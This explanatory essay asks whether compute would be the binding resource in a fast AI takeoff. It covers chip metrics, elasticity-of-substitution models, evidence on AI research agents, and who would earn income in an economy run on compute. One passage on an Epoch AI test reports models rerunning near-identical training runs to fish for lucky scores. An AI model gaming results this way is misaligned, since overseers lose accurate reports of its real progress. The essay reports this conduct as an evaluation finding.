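# Compute in a fast AI takeoff: whether it would be the limiting resource, and who decides who gets it

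## What is compute, and what is meant by an AI takeoff?

Compute is the computing capacity that AI runs on. It consists of working chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Companies need it to build and run AI models, and it is their largest single cost. An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Any AI that drove a takeoff would run on chips, so some argue that whoever held the chips at that point would have unusual power over what followed, and that societies should decide in advance who gets to use them.

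### Chips, and why developers link thousands of them

An AI chip is a processor built or adapted for AI work. An AI model is essentially a huge collection of numbers called weights, and using the model means repeatedly multiplying and adding those numbers. An AI chip can do far more of these calculations at once than an ordinary processor. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs (which descend from graphics chips), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

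Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Using half as many bits for each number makes the numbers less precise but roughly doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100, which cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and about half as many at 16 bits.

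Even that is very little next to the size of the job. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A formula from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turns operations into chip time:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training. At 30 percent, and with 16-bit numbers, a run of Grok 4's size needs about 470 million chip-hours, so a single H100 would take more than 53,000 years. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. Finishing in that time would take roughly 71,000 H100s. These chips must constantly exchange results over fast connections, so developers gather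 them in specialised data centres.

### Training, experiments and inference

Developers train a model by using chips to process enormous amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's weights until its outputs improve. Before a developer commits to a big training run, its researchers try ideas at small and then larger scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Research compute covers both this experimental work and the training. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or for the developer's own work.

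The final training run, which produces a named model, accounts for a fairly small part of spending on research compute, though public discussion tends to focus on it. Denain and Wu estimate that it made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed the relevant spending, they estimate 12.3 and 22.6 percent. Three companies are a small sample, and these are shares of spending rather than of computation performed, which may be split differently because chips probably sit idle more often during experiments. Still, if a shortage of research compute did hold AI back, it would probably do so mainly by limiting experiments.

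The split between research and inference varies by company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after research had taken the larger share the year before. Anthropic leans further towards research. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. These accounts classify compute by its purpose, which can differ from what the chips were doing. When a developer uses its own model to write code for a research project, the chips are doing inference, but the cost is probably counted as R&D.

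### Counting compute in H100-equivalents

Most large fleets mix several kinds of chip, so a simple count of chips is misleading. To convert a fleet to H100-equivalents (H100e), Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, instead uses "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operation rate by the number of bits in each number. For the H100 that gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The two methods agree for most recent chips and differ mainly for older ones that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic.

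Companies often disclose their compute as electrical power, which has to be converted into a number of chips. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* gives the company's compute as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has the information needed to convert the 2025 figure.

The first step is to decide what the 1.9 gigawatts measures. Epoch AI takes it to be the power of the computing equipment alone, without cooling and other overheads. Next comes the power per chip. An H100, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws about 1,453 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. Epoch AI infers from Nvidia's sales that OpenAI had about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every Blackwell chip. So:

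(1.48 × 1 + 1 × 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 1 × 2,090) watts ≈ 945 H100e per megawatt

1,900 megawatts × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100e

Epoch AI's full model also allows for older, less efficient chips and for error in each input. Its central estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The largest uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and the rest of the building. Epoch AI gives that a one-in-ten chance, and it would lower the estimate to just over a million. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and the going rental price of chips, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by then.

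H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H800, a variant for the Chinese market, counts as one H100e although its connections to other chips are slower. Leaving out other aspects of performance matters most for inference, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. A forecast in H100e could therefore understate how quickly the number of AI workers might rise.

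### From training a model to running many copies

Training and inference use the same arithmetic. During inference, chips pass data forward through the model's weights to produce an answer. Training also requires them to work backward through the model to find how each weight should change. Switching a chip from one job to the other mostly means loading different software. Some training consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times, and the training process reinforces whatever worked.

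By a standard approximation, training a model takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, and generating a token takes about two. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. At the same utilisation, the same chips could generate 60 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 7 million a second. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, the chips could run around 140,000 copies continuously. Utilisation is usually lower in inference than in training, but even at a fifth of the training level, the chips could run about 28,000 copies.

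If those copies could do AI research, the developer would gain a very large research staff on the day training ended, without buying any more chips. But it would have to divide its chips between running the AI researchers and running their experiments.

Some compute is harder to reassign. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and the developer may have no operational control over those chips. Epoch AI estimates that whether they are counted changes estimates of a developer's compute by 10 to 25 percent. More specialised hardware could also make reassignment harder. OpenAI now has its own chip, Jalapeño, and Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, credits hardware designed for the company's workloads with gains in speed and efficiency. If developers came to rely on chips that run models well but train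 them badly, they could quickly switch less of their fleet from running models to training them.

### Takeoff and its three feedback loops

A fast takeoff lasts months rather than many years. There is no agreed test for "roughly human ability", but the usual starting point is AI that can do the work of the people who build AI, because such AI could then speed up its own development. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an introduction from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, assumes such a digital worker exists and discusses what would follow. Three feedback loops are relevant to compute, and they run at very different speeds.

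The software feedback loop is probably the quickest. AI researchers find better algorithms, the next model is more capable or needs less compute to run, and the same chips then support more and better AI researchers. If this loop alone produced accelerating progress, without any additional chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. A cycle requires no new factories, so it could take only as long as the experiments and training. At least one leading developer, Anthropic, seems to be aiming for something like this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock-market filing as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, its core business plan.

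AI could also design better chips. Computation per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, and AI might well shorten that doubling time. But manufacturers still have to make each new chip, and data centres have to install it, before it can help design the next one.

The remaining loop is the production of more chips. AI could help run the factories, earn the money that pays for new ones and perhaps, in time, direct the robots that build them. This loop is likely to be the slowest because it involves construction and heavy equipment. But capacity is already growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, through both better chip designs and larger volumes. At that pace, it would grow by about 80 percent in six months. Treating the number of chips as fixed during a fast takeoff is therefore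 a simplification, and it becomes less accurate the longer the takeoff lasts.

### What it means for compute to be binding

An input is binding when a shortage of it limits the pace of the whole process while the other inputs are plentiful. Epoch AI judged that high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive component of every leading AI chip, was perhaps the most binding constraint on chip production in late 2025. More memory would have meant more chips, whereas more of the other parts would mostly have gone unused. Once memory makers catch up, another part of the process will become the binding constraint.

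A resource can be important or expensive without being binding. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls compute a "major bottleneck", based partly on a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on it as on salaries. Spending on that scale shows that compute is useful, but not whether an extra thousand chips would speed up research more than an extra good idea would.

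A shortage of compute for one use is also only weak evidence of a shortage for another. Demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which suggests that customers want more inference than the world's chips can deliver. Researchers compete with those customers for the same hardware, but they may not be equally short of compute.

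AI progress would not stop if compute were the limiting resource. Epoch AI points out that companies can keep researching and training new models on a fixed amount of compute. How fast they could progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as compute.

### The claim in three steps

The argument for treating compute as the key resource of a takeoff runs as follows:

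1. In a fast takeoff, compute would limit how quickly AI progressed.
2. Those who held compute would therefore gain economic and political power.
3. The allocation of compute, meaning who gets to use how much of it, must therefore be arranged early.

IAPS supplies much of the case for the first two steps. In its essay, IAPS compares compute to oil, since both are scarce, concentrated, controllable and useful to economies and armies. It suggests that compute may become "directly convertible into many forms of cognitive labor". It also acknowledges two opposing views. One is that compute is just one input among many, like talent or data. The other is that compute is an abundant commodity which nobody can usefully control while software keeps getting more efficient.

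Each step can fail separately. The first fails if AI researchers can make fast progress with few experiments, or if something else, such as data or slow tests in the physical world, limits them before compute does.

The second could fail even if compute did limit the pace of research. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, so the chips' owner, their user and the government with authority over the data center are often different parties, and it is not obvious which of them would hold the power. Competition might also pass most of the gains on to customers. Conversely, compute could bring power without limiting research. If software improved quickly using few chips, running the resulting models at scale would still take many, and the holder of a large fleet could put more AI workers on any task than its rivals could.

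The third step holds only if arrangements made during a takeoff would come too late and arrangements made beforehand would survive once the stakes had risen. A government that could redirect chips within weeks would have less reason to commit itself years ahead, and a company that had promised some of its chips before the takeoff might refuse to hand them over.

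## Would compute be what limits progress in a fast takeoff?

A developer that had just trained a capable AI researcher could run tens of thousands of copies on its existing chips, which might start a software intelligence explosion. But if the copies mostly had to wait for chips to test their ideas on, the developer would gain far less than one might expect from so many researchers. Nobody has been in this position yet, so the debate rests on an economic model, some historical data and early measurements of how much AI agents already help.

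### The constant-elasticity model

Economists often describe production from two inputs with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) model. For AI research, let K be the compute available for experiments, L the amount of cognitive labour, whether human or AI, and Y the pace of software progress. Then:

Y = (a K^r + (1 − a) L^r)^(1/r)

K, L and Y are measured relative to today, so each equals 1 now and Y = 10 is ten times today's pace. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is compute's share of the contribution at the starting point. The exponent r determines how easily labour can replace compute, and the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − r).

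We can test whether compute limits progress by holding K at 1 and letting L grow without bound. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero, the labour term vanishes, and Y approaches a^(1/r). With a = 0.5 and r = −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5) = 32. With r = −0.5, it is 0.5^(−2) = 4, so even with an unlimited number of perfect AI researchers, software progress could be at most four times as fast as today.

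As r approaches zero, the formula becomes Y = K^a L^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. Progress then has no ceiling as labour grows, even if compute is fixed. With a = 0.5, every hundredfold increase in labour makes progress ten times faster, however few chips there are. If r is positive, labour can replace compute, and some research output remains even when K is zero. That is hard to take literally in AI research, because training the improved model eventually requires compute.

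The table gives the speed-up for several values of r, with a = 0.5 and compute fixed.

| r | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

The rows barely differ with ten times the labour but diverge enormously later, so small differences in r that would be very hard to detect today could determine how a takeoff went.

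The ceiling also depends on compute's weight, a, which gets less attention. At r = −0.2, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 32 to about 410, and raising it to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to 6. Company budgets are some evidence for a high value. In this model, a cost-minimising firm spends on each input in proportion to its weight, and OpenAI reportedly spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. But the compute figure includes compute for customers, and the salary figure probably leaves out the shares that make up much of a researcher's pay, so the ratio is a rough guide at best.

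### What four companies' choices suggest

The obvious next step is to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, did this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. They put the CES formula inside a larger equation for the quality of algorithms, A:

rate of change of A = θ × A^φ × Y^λ

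Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, which allows for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. The exponent φ determines whether further proportional gains get easier to find as algorithms improve (φ > 1) or harder (φ < 1).

The conditions for an explosion depend on the elasticity. When it is above 1, software progress can accelerate without limit if φ + λ > 1, which earlier researchers considered possible. At exactly 1, the condition is stricter, φ + (1 − a)λ > 1, because labour contributes only part of the research effort. Below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so φ alone must exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. These conditions apply only to growth that accelerates without end. A burst that raised progress to 20 times its present pace and then faded would transform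 the world without meeting them.

The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute. To estimate it, they assume that each company chooses its mix of compute and staff to minimise costs. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if companies can easily substitute compute for researchers, they should have bought far more compute per employee.

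The simple version of this regression gives an elasticity of 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 when calculated by simulation, and the larger error implies a 95 percent range of roughly 1.3 to 3.9. On this estimate, a shortage of compute would not stop an intelligence explosion.

The second version assumes that research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, which need more compute as models grow. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 when estimated by simulation). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

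The two results come from the same 27 company-years of data. They disagree because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies bought much more compute per employee as compute got cheaper, which looks like substituting compute for staff. But training runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of relying more on staff, as if neither compute nor staff could replace the other.

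I would trust neither number very far, and neither do their producers.

Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI's research spending in 2024 was a third of its training spending, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio was constant, getting its value wrong does no harm, but if it changed over time, both estimates would be biased. Assuming a constant ratio is especially damaging to the second estimate, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

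The first estimate is also less certain than its standard error suggests. Using only data from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49, and the uncertainty range includes values below 1. A different calculation of compute prices gives 0.89, with a simulated standard error of 0.12. The paper describes that result as qualitatively similar, but it is below the crucial threshold of 1. With a = 0.5, it implies a ceiling of about 325 times today's pace, far too high to matter early in a takeoff.

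### Why the bottleneck may be weaker than it looks

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion often use elasticity estimates from other industries. Epoch AI once cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to an r of about −0.4 and a ceiling of five or six times today's pace. Tom Davidson responds to this argument in a research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of r range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace, and argues that r for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0.

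One of Davidson's objections is that these estimates are extrapolated too far. The studies behind them typically cover settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. A takeoff could change it by a factor of thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the CES formula over anything like that range. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AIs doing research could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed by what factor progress would speed up if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median. Their median guess was six.

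If the formula is unreliable far outside the data, we can't use it to show either that compute will stop an explosion or that r stays near zero.

Davidson argues more specifically that researchers need experiments, and compute matters only because experiments use it. Abundant AI labour could get more out of the same compute by testing ideas on smaller models, designing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising the code that runs them. Whenever algorithms became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea at a thousandth of the scale, so figures from manufacturing may overstate the compute bottleneck.

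Sceptics reply that small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones. Some techniques work only on small models, others work only on large ones, and combining several improvements in one large model is itself difficult. Better algorithms do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments that a fixed stock of chips can run, because they also raise the frontier. Ideas also get harder to find. Once AI researchers had made experiments as efficient as possible, each new discovery would take more experiments, and progress on the same chips would slow.

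Davidson answers that this argument would also apply to the previous decade, when algorithms kept improving even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. That number fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This is a good reason to doubt that progress strictly requires near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence that they hardly matter, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same years and may have made up for having fewer experiments.

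Davidson also considers any ceiling below 10 implausible, and any below 30 somewhat implausible. A ceiling of six would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers, given all of today's chips, would improve algorithms only six times as fast as people do now. He bases these thresholds on conversations with AI researchers and on listing what such a workforce could do. His preferred range for r depends mostly on this judgement, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

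He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, so it doubles if a new method halves the computation needed for a given result. He thinks bottlenecks would probably have little effect until AI labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. The table above suggests that they might matter somewhat sooner, because with 1,000 times the labour, progress is 32 times faster at r = 0 but only about 10 times faster at r = −0.2.

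### Greenblatt's estimate from past progress

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance that a software-only takeoff is feasible at roughly 50 percent. His threshold is a gain in effective compute of more than 500-fold above the existing trend, equal to about five years of ordinary algorithmic progress. This is much lower than Davidson's threshold, so the two estimates are closer than they appear.

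Greenblatt estimated from the recent history of language models that each year algorithms had become 3 to 4 times as efficient, the hardware available to developers had grown about 4-fold, and research labour, adjusted for quality and for the difficulty of working in parallel, had grown about 1.6-fold. From his own guesses and some informal polling, he judged that researchers with a tenth of the compute would progress about 2.5 times more slowly. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6. He assumed r = 0, so his calculation has no hard ceiling.

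His first version contained an error, which a reader corrected with his agreement. The corrected calculation goes as follows:

yearly growth in combined inputs = 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6 ≈ 2.3

doublings of efficiency per doubling of inputs = ln 3.5 ÷ ln 2.3 ≈ 1.5

doublings of efficiency per doubling of labour alone = 0.6 × 1.5 ≈ 0.9

If the last number is above 1, each doubling of AI labour more than doubles software efficiency, which then supplies more than another doubling of labour, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress gradually slows. If efficiency grew 4-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the number would be 0.99.

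Greenblatt then suggested a further adjustment, because better algorithms allow more copies of a model to run and also make each copy more capable. Doubling algorithmic efficiency might therefore roughly quadruple the useful labour, which would double the result to about 1.8, well above the threshold. The conclusion therefore depends on how much extra ability is worth compared with extra copies, which nobody has measured well. The calculation also assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute, so it cannot show whether a hard bottleneck exists.

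### What AI agents were doing in late 2026

AI contributed little to AI research when Davidson and Greenblatt made these estimates, but that has changed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) stated that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), examined where agents speed up research and where they remain weak.

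According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the November study estimated that agents completed 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The median researcher's agent use would cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

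Results varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference systems, and that the heaviest users consumed up to $23,000 of AI a day. People at OpenAI still complained about agents' research judgement. When they sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to humans, but they said OpenAI's coding agent helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

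Epoch AI tested that judgement directly by giving two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was the gain from a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's best attempt achieved 35 percent of that gain on a generous reading, or 15 percent after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

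Both models also wasted compute. They reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, which Fable 5 wrote in its notes was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models that had probably seen the published technique in training still failed to match its results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remained bottlenecks. With more GPU-hours, these models might mostly have run more bad experiments. However, the test covers one technique and models that already have successors, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been very fast.

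Evidence from OpenAI suggests that compute is still scarce. In August 2026, security restrictions cut the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59 percent in a week. Researchers quickly moved other models' work onto the chips, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. This shows that they had other uses waiting for the chips, though those uses may have been less valuable than the original ones. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" and expects that it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

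Measured speed-ups remain modest. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 while making a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much faster a whole research programme would run with AI than without it. In a broader assessment reported by The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but it had no controlled comparison.

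We cannot yet determine the elasticity from these figures. Suppose, very generously, that an agent-workday equals a human one, so 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher increase total labour to 6.7 times its original level. With a = 0.5 and fixed compute, the CES formula then predicts a speed-up of 2.1 at r = −0.5, 2.4 at r = −0.2 and 2.6 at r = 0. Anthropic's measured range includes all three. A developer could therefore see AI roughly double its pace of research without knowing whether the maximum speed-up was fourfold (r = −0.5) or unlimited (r = 0).

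### AI researchers also run on compute

The simple model treats labour and compute as separate inputs. That made sense when the labour was human. AI researchers run on inference compute, so in a takeoff compute enters both sides of the formula. Whitfill and Wu write total labour as:

L = H + A × K_inf ÷ c

H is human labour, K_inf is the inference compute set aside for AI researchers, and c is the compute one AI researcher initially needs. As algorithms improve, A rises and the same chips support more AI researchers.

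This use of compute is growing quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases the rate in its title on the value of researchers' usage at list prices. Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes a statement accompanying GPT-5.6 that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, so it must eventually stop growing, and any further increase in AI labour would then have to come from more efficient models or more chips.

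The formula also gives the best way to split a fixed fleet between AI researchers and their experiments. If a = 0.5, r = −0.2 and the fleet starts evenly split, the best share for AI researchers falls to about 24 percent once they become a thousand times more efficient. Labour is then so plentiful that the developer does better by moving chips to experiments. This raises the ceiling by at most a factor of two, since experiments can only go from half the fleet to all of it. At r = 0, the best split stays the same however efficient the researchers become.

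Once AI does nearly all the research, substituting labour for compute still takes compute, because the AI researchers run on chips. Doubling the chips doubles both the number of AI researchers and the compute for their experiments. In the CES formula, this doubles research effort whatever the value of r. A developer with twice as many chips as a rival and equally good software would therefore put in twice the research effort, though its progress would be less than twice as fast if researchers duplicated each other's work. So even if a fixed stock of chips allowed an explosion, the speed of each developer's explosion would still depend on how many chips it had.

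### What this means for a takeoff lasting months

If algorithms now become 3.5 times as efficient each year, Davidson's threshold of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute represents about nine years of progress. Reaching it in one year would require an average pace about nine times today's, and reaching it in six months would require about 18 times. With a = 0.5, the ceiling is nine times today's pace when r is about −0.31, and 18 times when r is about −0.24. The manufacturing figure of −0.4 would rule out both speeds.

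In the upper part of the plausible range for r, progress could reach either nine or 18 times today's pace, but the labour needed varies greatly. At r = 0, a developer would need about 85 times its present research labour to reach nine times today's pace, and about 340 times to reach 18. At r = −0.2, it would need about 550 times and 46,000 times. These requirements are minimums, because they ignore that ideas tend to get harder to find. The training fleet in the earlier example could run between 28,000 and 140,000 copies of its model. For a developer with 1,000 researchers, that is 28 to 140 times the staff, before allowing for the copies' greater speed and longer hours.

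Compute is therefore unlikely to prevent an initial acceleration. With ten times the present labour, progress would be more than twice as fast as today even if r = −0.5, and the main limits may be the agents' judgement and reliability. As those improve and AI labour becomes abundant, compute matters more. If r = −0.2, extra compute and extra labour start out equally useful. Once labour has grown a thousandfold, 1 percent more compute for experiments speeds progress by about 0.8 percent, while 1 percent more labour speeds it by about 0.2 percent.

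In a takeoff lasting months, new chips would keep arriving, and any ceiling compute places on progress would rise in proportion to the stock of chips. But large training runs can themselves take months, so a developer could complete very few of them, and most gains would have to come from shorter runs or from improving models it had already trained. Progress seems less likely to hit a hard limit than to reach a point where each further gain depends mainly on chips. Current evidence does not show whether that point would come after a few years' worth of progress or several decades' worth.

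## Would control of compute bring economic and political power?

Chips would matter in a takeoff even if they did not limit research, because every AI worker needs some to run on. Economists have begun to work out who would earn the income in an economy with many AI workers. How that income would turn into political power is less clear, partly because four parties can each have some control over the same compute: the company that owns the chips, the company that rents them, the developer whose model runs on them and the state where they are located.

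### Restrepo's economy, in which AI can do all work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn compute into every kind of work that people do. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. In his model, the quantity X of any kind of work is:

X = L + Q ÷ α

L is the human labour used in the work, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human labour. α is infinite while AI cannot do the work. Restrepo assumes that every α eventually becomes finite and that the total stock of compute grows without limit.

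He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and national defence. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, literature and perhaps the work of academic economists, can stay fixed in quantity while everything else grows.

Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. This includes work that people are relatively better at than AI, because the supply of human labour is fixed. If only people produced energy, its supply would stay flat while the rest of the economy grew, and its price would rise until using chips to produce it became profitable. People may keep some supplementary work, because the chips are worth more elsewhere.

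If all work is bottleneck work, output then settles at:

Y = A × (total compute + the compute-equivalent of all workers)

wage = A × the worker's compute-equivalent

A is the output that one more unit of compute adds and, in a competitive market, also the rent that unit earns. A worker's compute-equivalent is the compute needed to replicate their work in the most compute-intensive task they can do. An employer would not pay a worker more than the rent on that compute, since the compute could do the same job, and would not need to pay less, since hiring the worker frees that compute for other uses. People in supplementary work that stays human earn even less than this rent, because otherwise someone would automate their work.

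As compute grows, output grows in proportion, but wages stay the same. Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

### A worked example at today's rents

Completed H100 rentals cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices are higher. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) reports a November median of $3.92 an hour for an H100 on demand and $3.26 for a reserved one.

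The number of chips per worker is much less certain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that the 480,000 H100-equivalent chips OpenAI then used for inference could do the work of about 7 million people, with a 90 percent range of 400,000 to 300 million, on tasks that AI could already perform. It compares the number of tokens GPT-5 generated in a day with the number a person's daily work might represent. Because chips run all day and people work about eight hours, the estimate implies roughly 0.2 chip-hours for each hour of human work. Dividing OpenAI's compute by one estimate of the human brain's computing power gives only about 100,000 workers, or five chips each. If the brain performs 10^18 operations a second, the top of the range Restrepo cites, one worker would need about 500 H100s running at full speed.

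| Chip-hours per hour of human work | Wage at $2.74 per chip-hour | Wage at $8 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0.55 | $1.60 |
| 5 | $13.70 | $40 |
| 500 | $1,370 | $4,000 |

Suppose that a worker earns $40 an hour and that an AI system needs five H100s to do the same job. At today's rent of $2.74 an hour per chip, the AI costs $13.70 an hour, so employers want to switch. If there are too few chips for all of them, they bid up the rent until it approaches $8 per chip, where the AI costs as much as the worker. A chip's owner then earns nearly three times as much from the same hardware. As more chips arrive, the rent falls, which pushes the wage down too.

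In the smoother of two transitions that Restrepo describes, compute is the constraint, so firms automate tasks gradually and wages move without jumps. In the other, compute is plentiful and the lack of better algorithms is the constraint, so a skill's wage drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with that skill could do.

Scarcity has already raised GPU rents. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. If an AI needed five H100s to do one worker's job, that increase would raise the hourly wage at which a person costs the same as the AI from $8.50 to $11.75.

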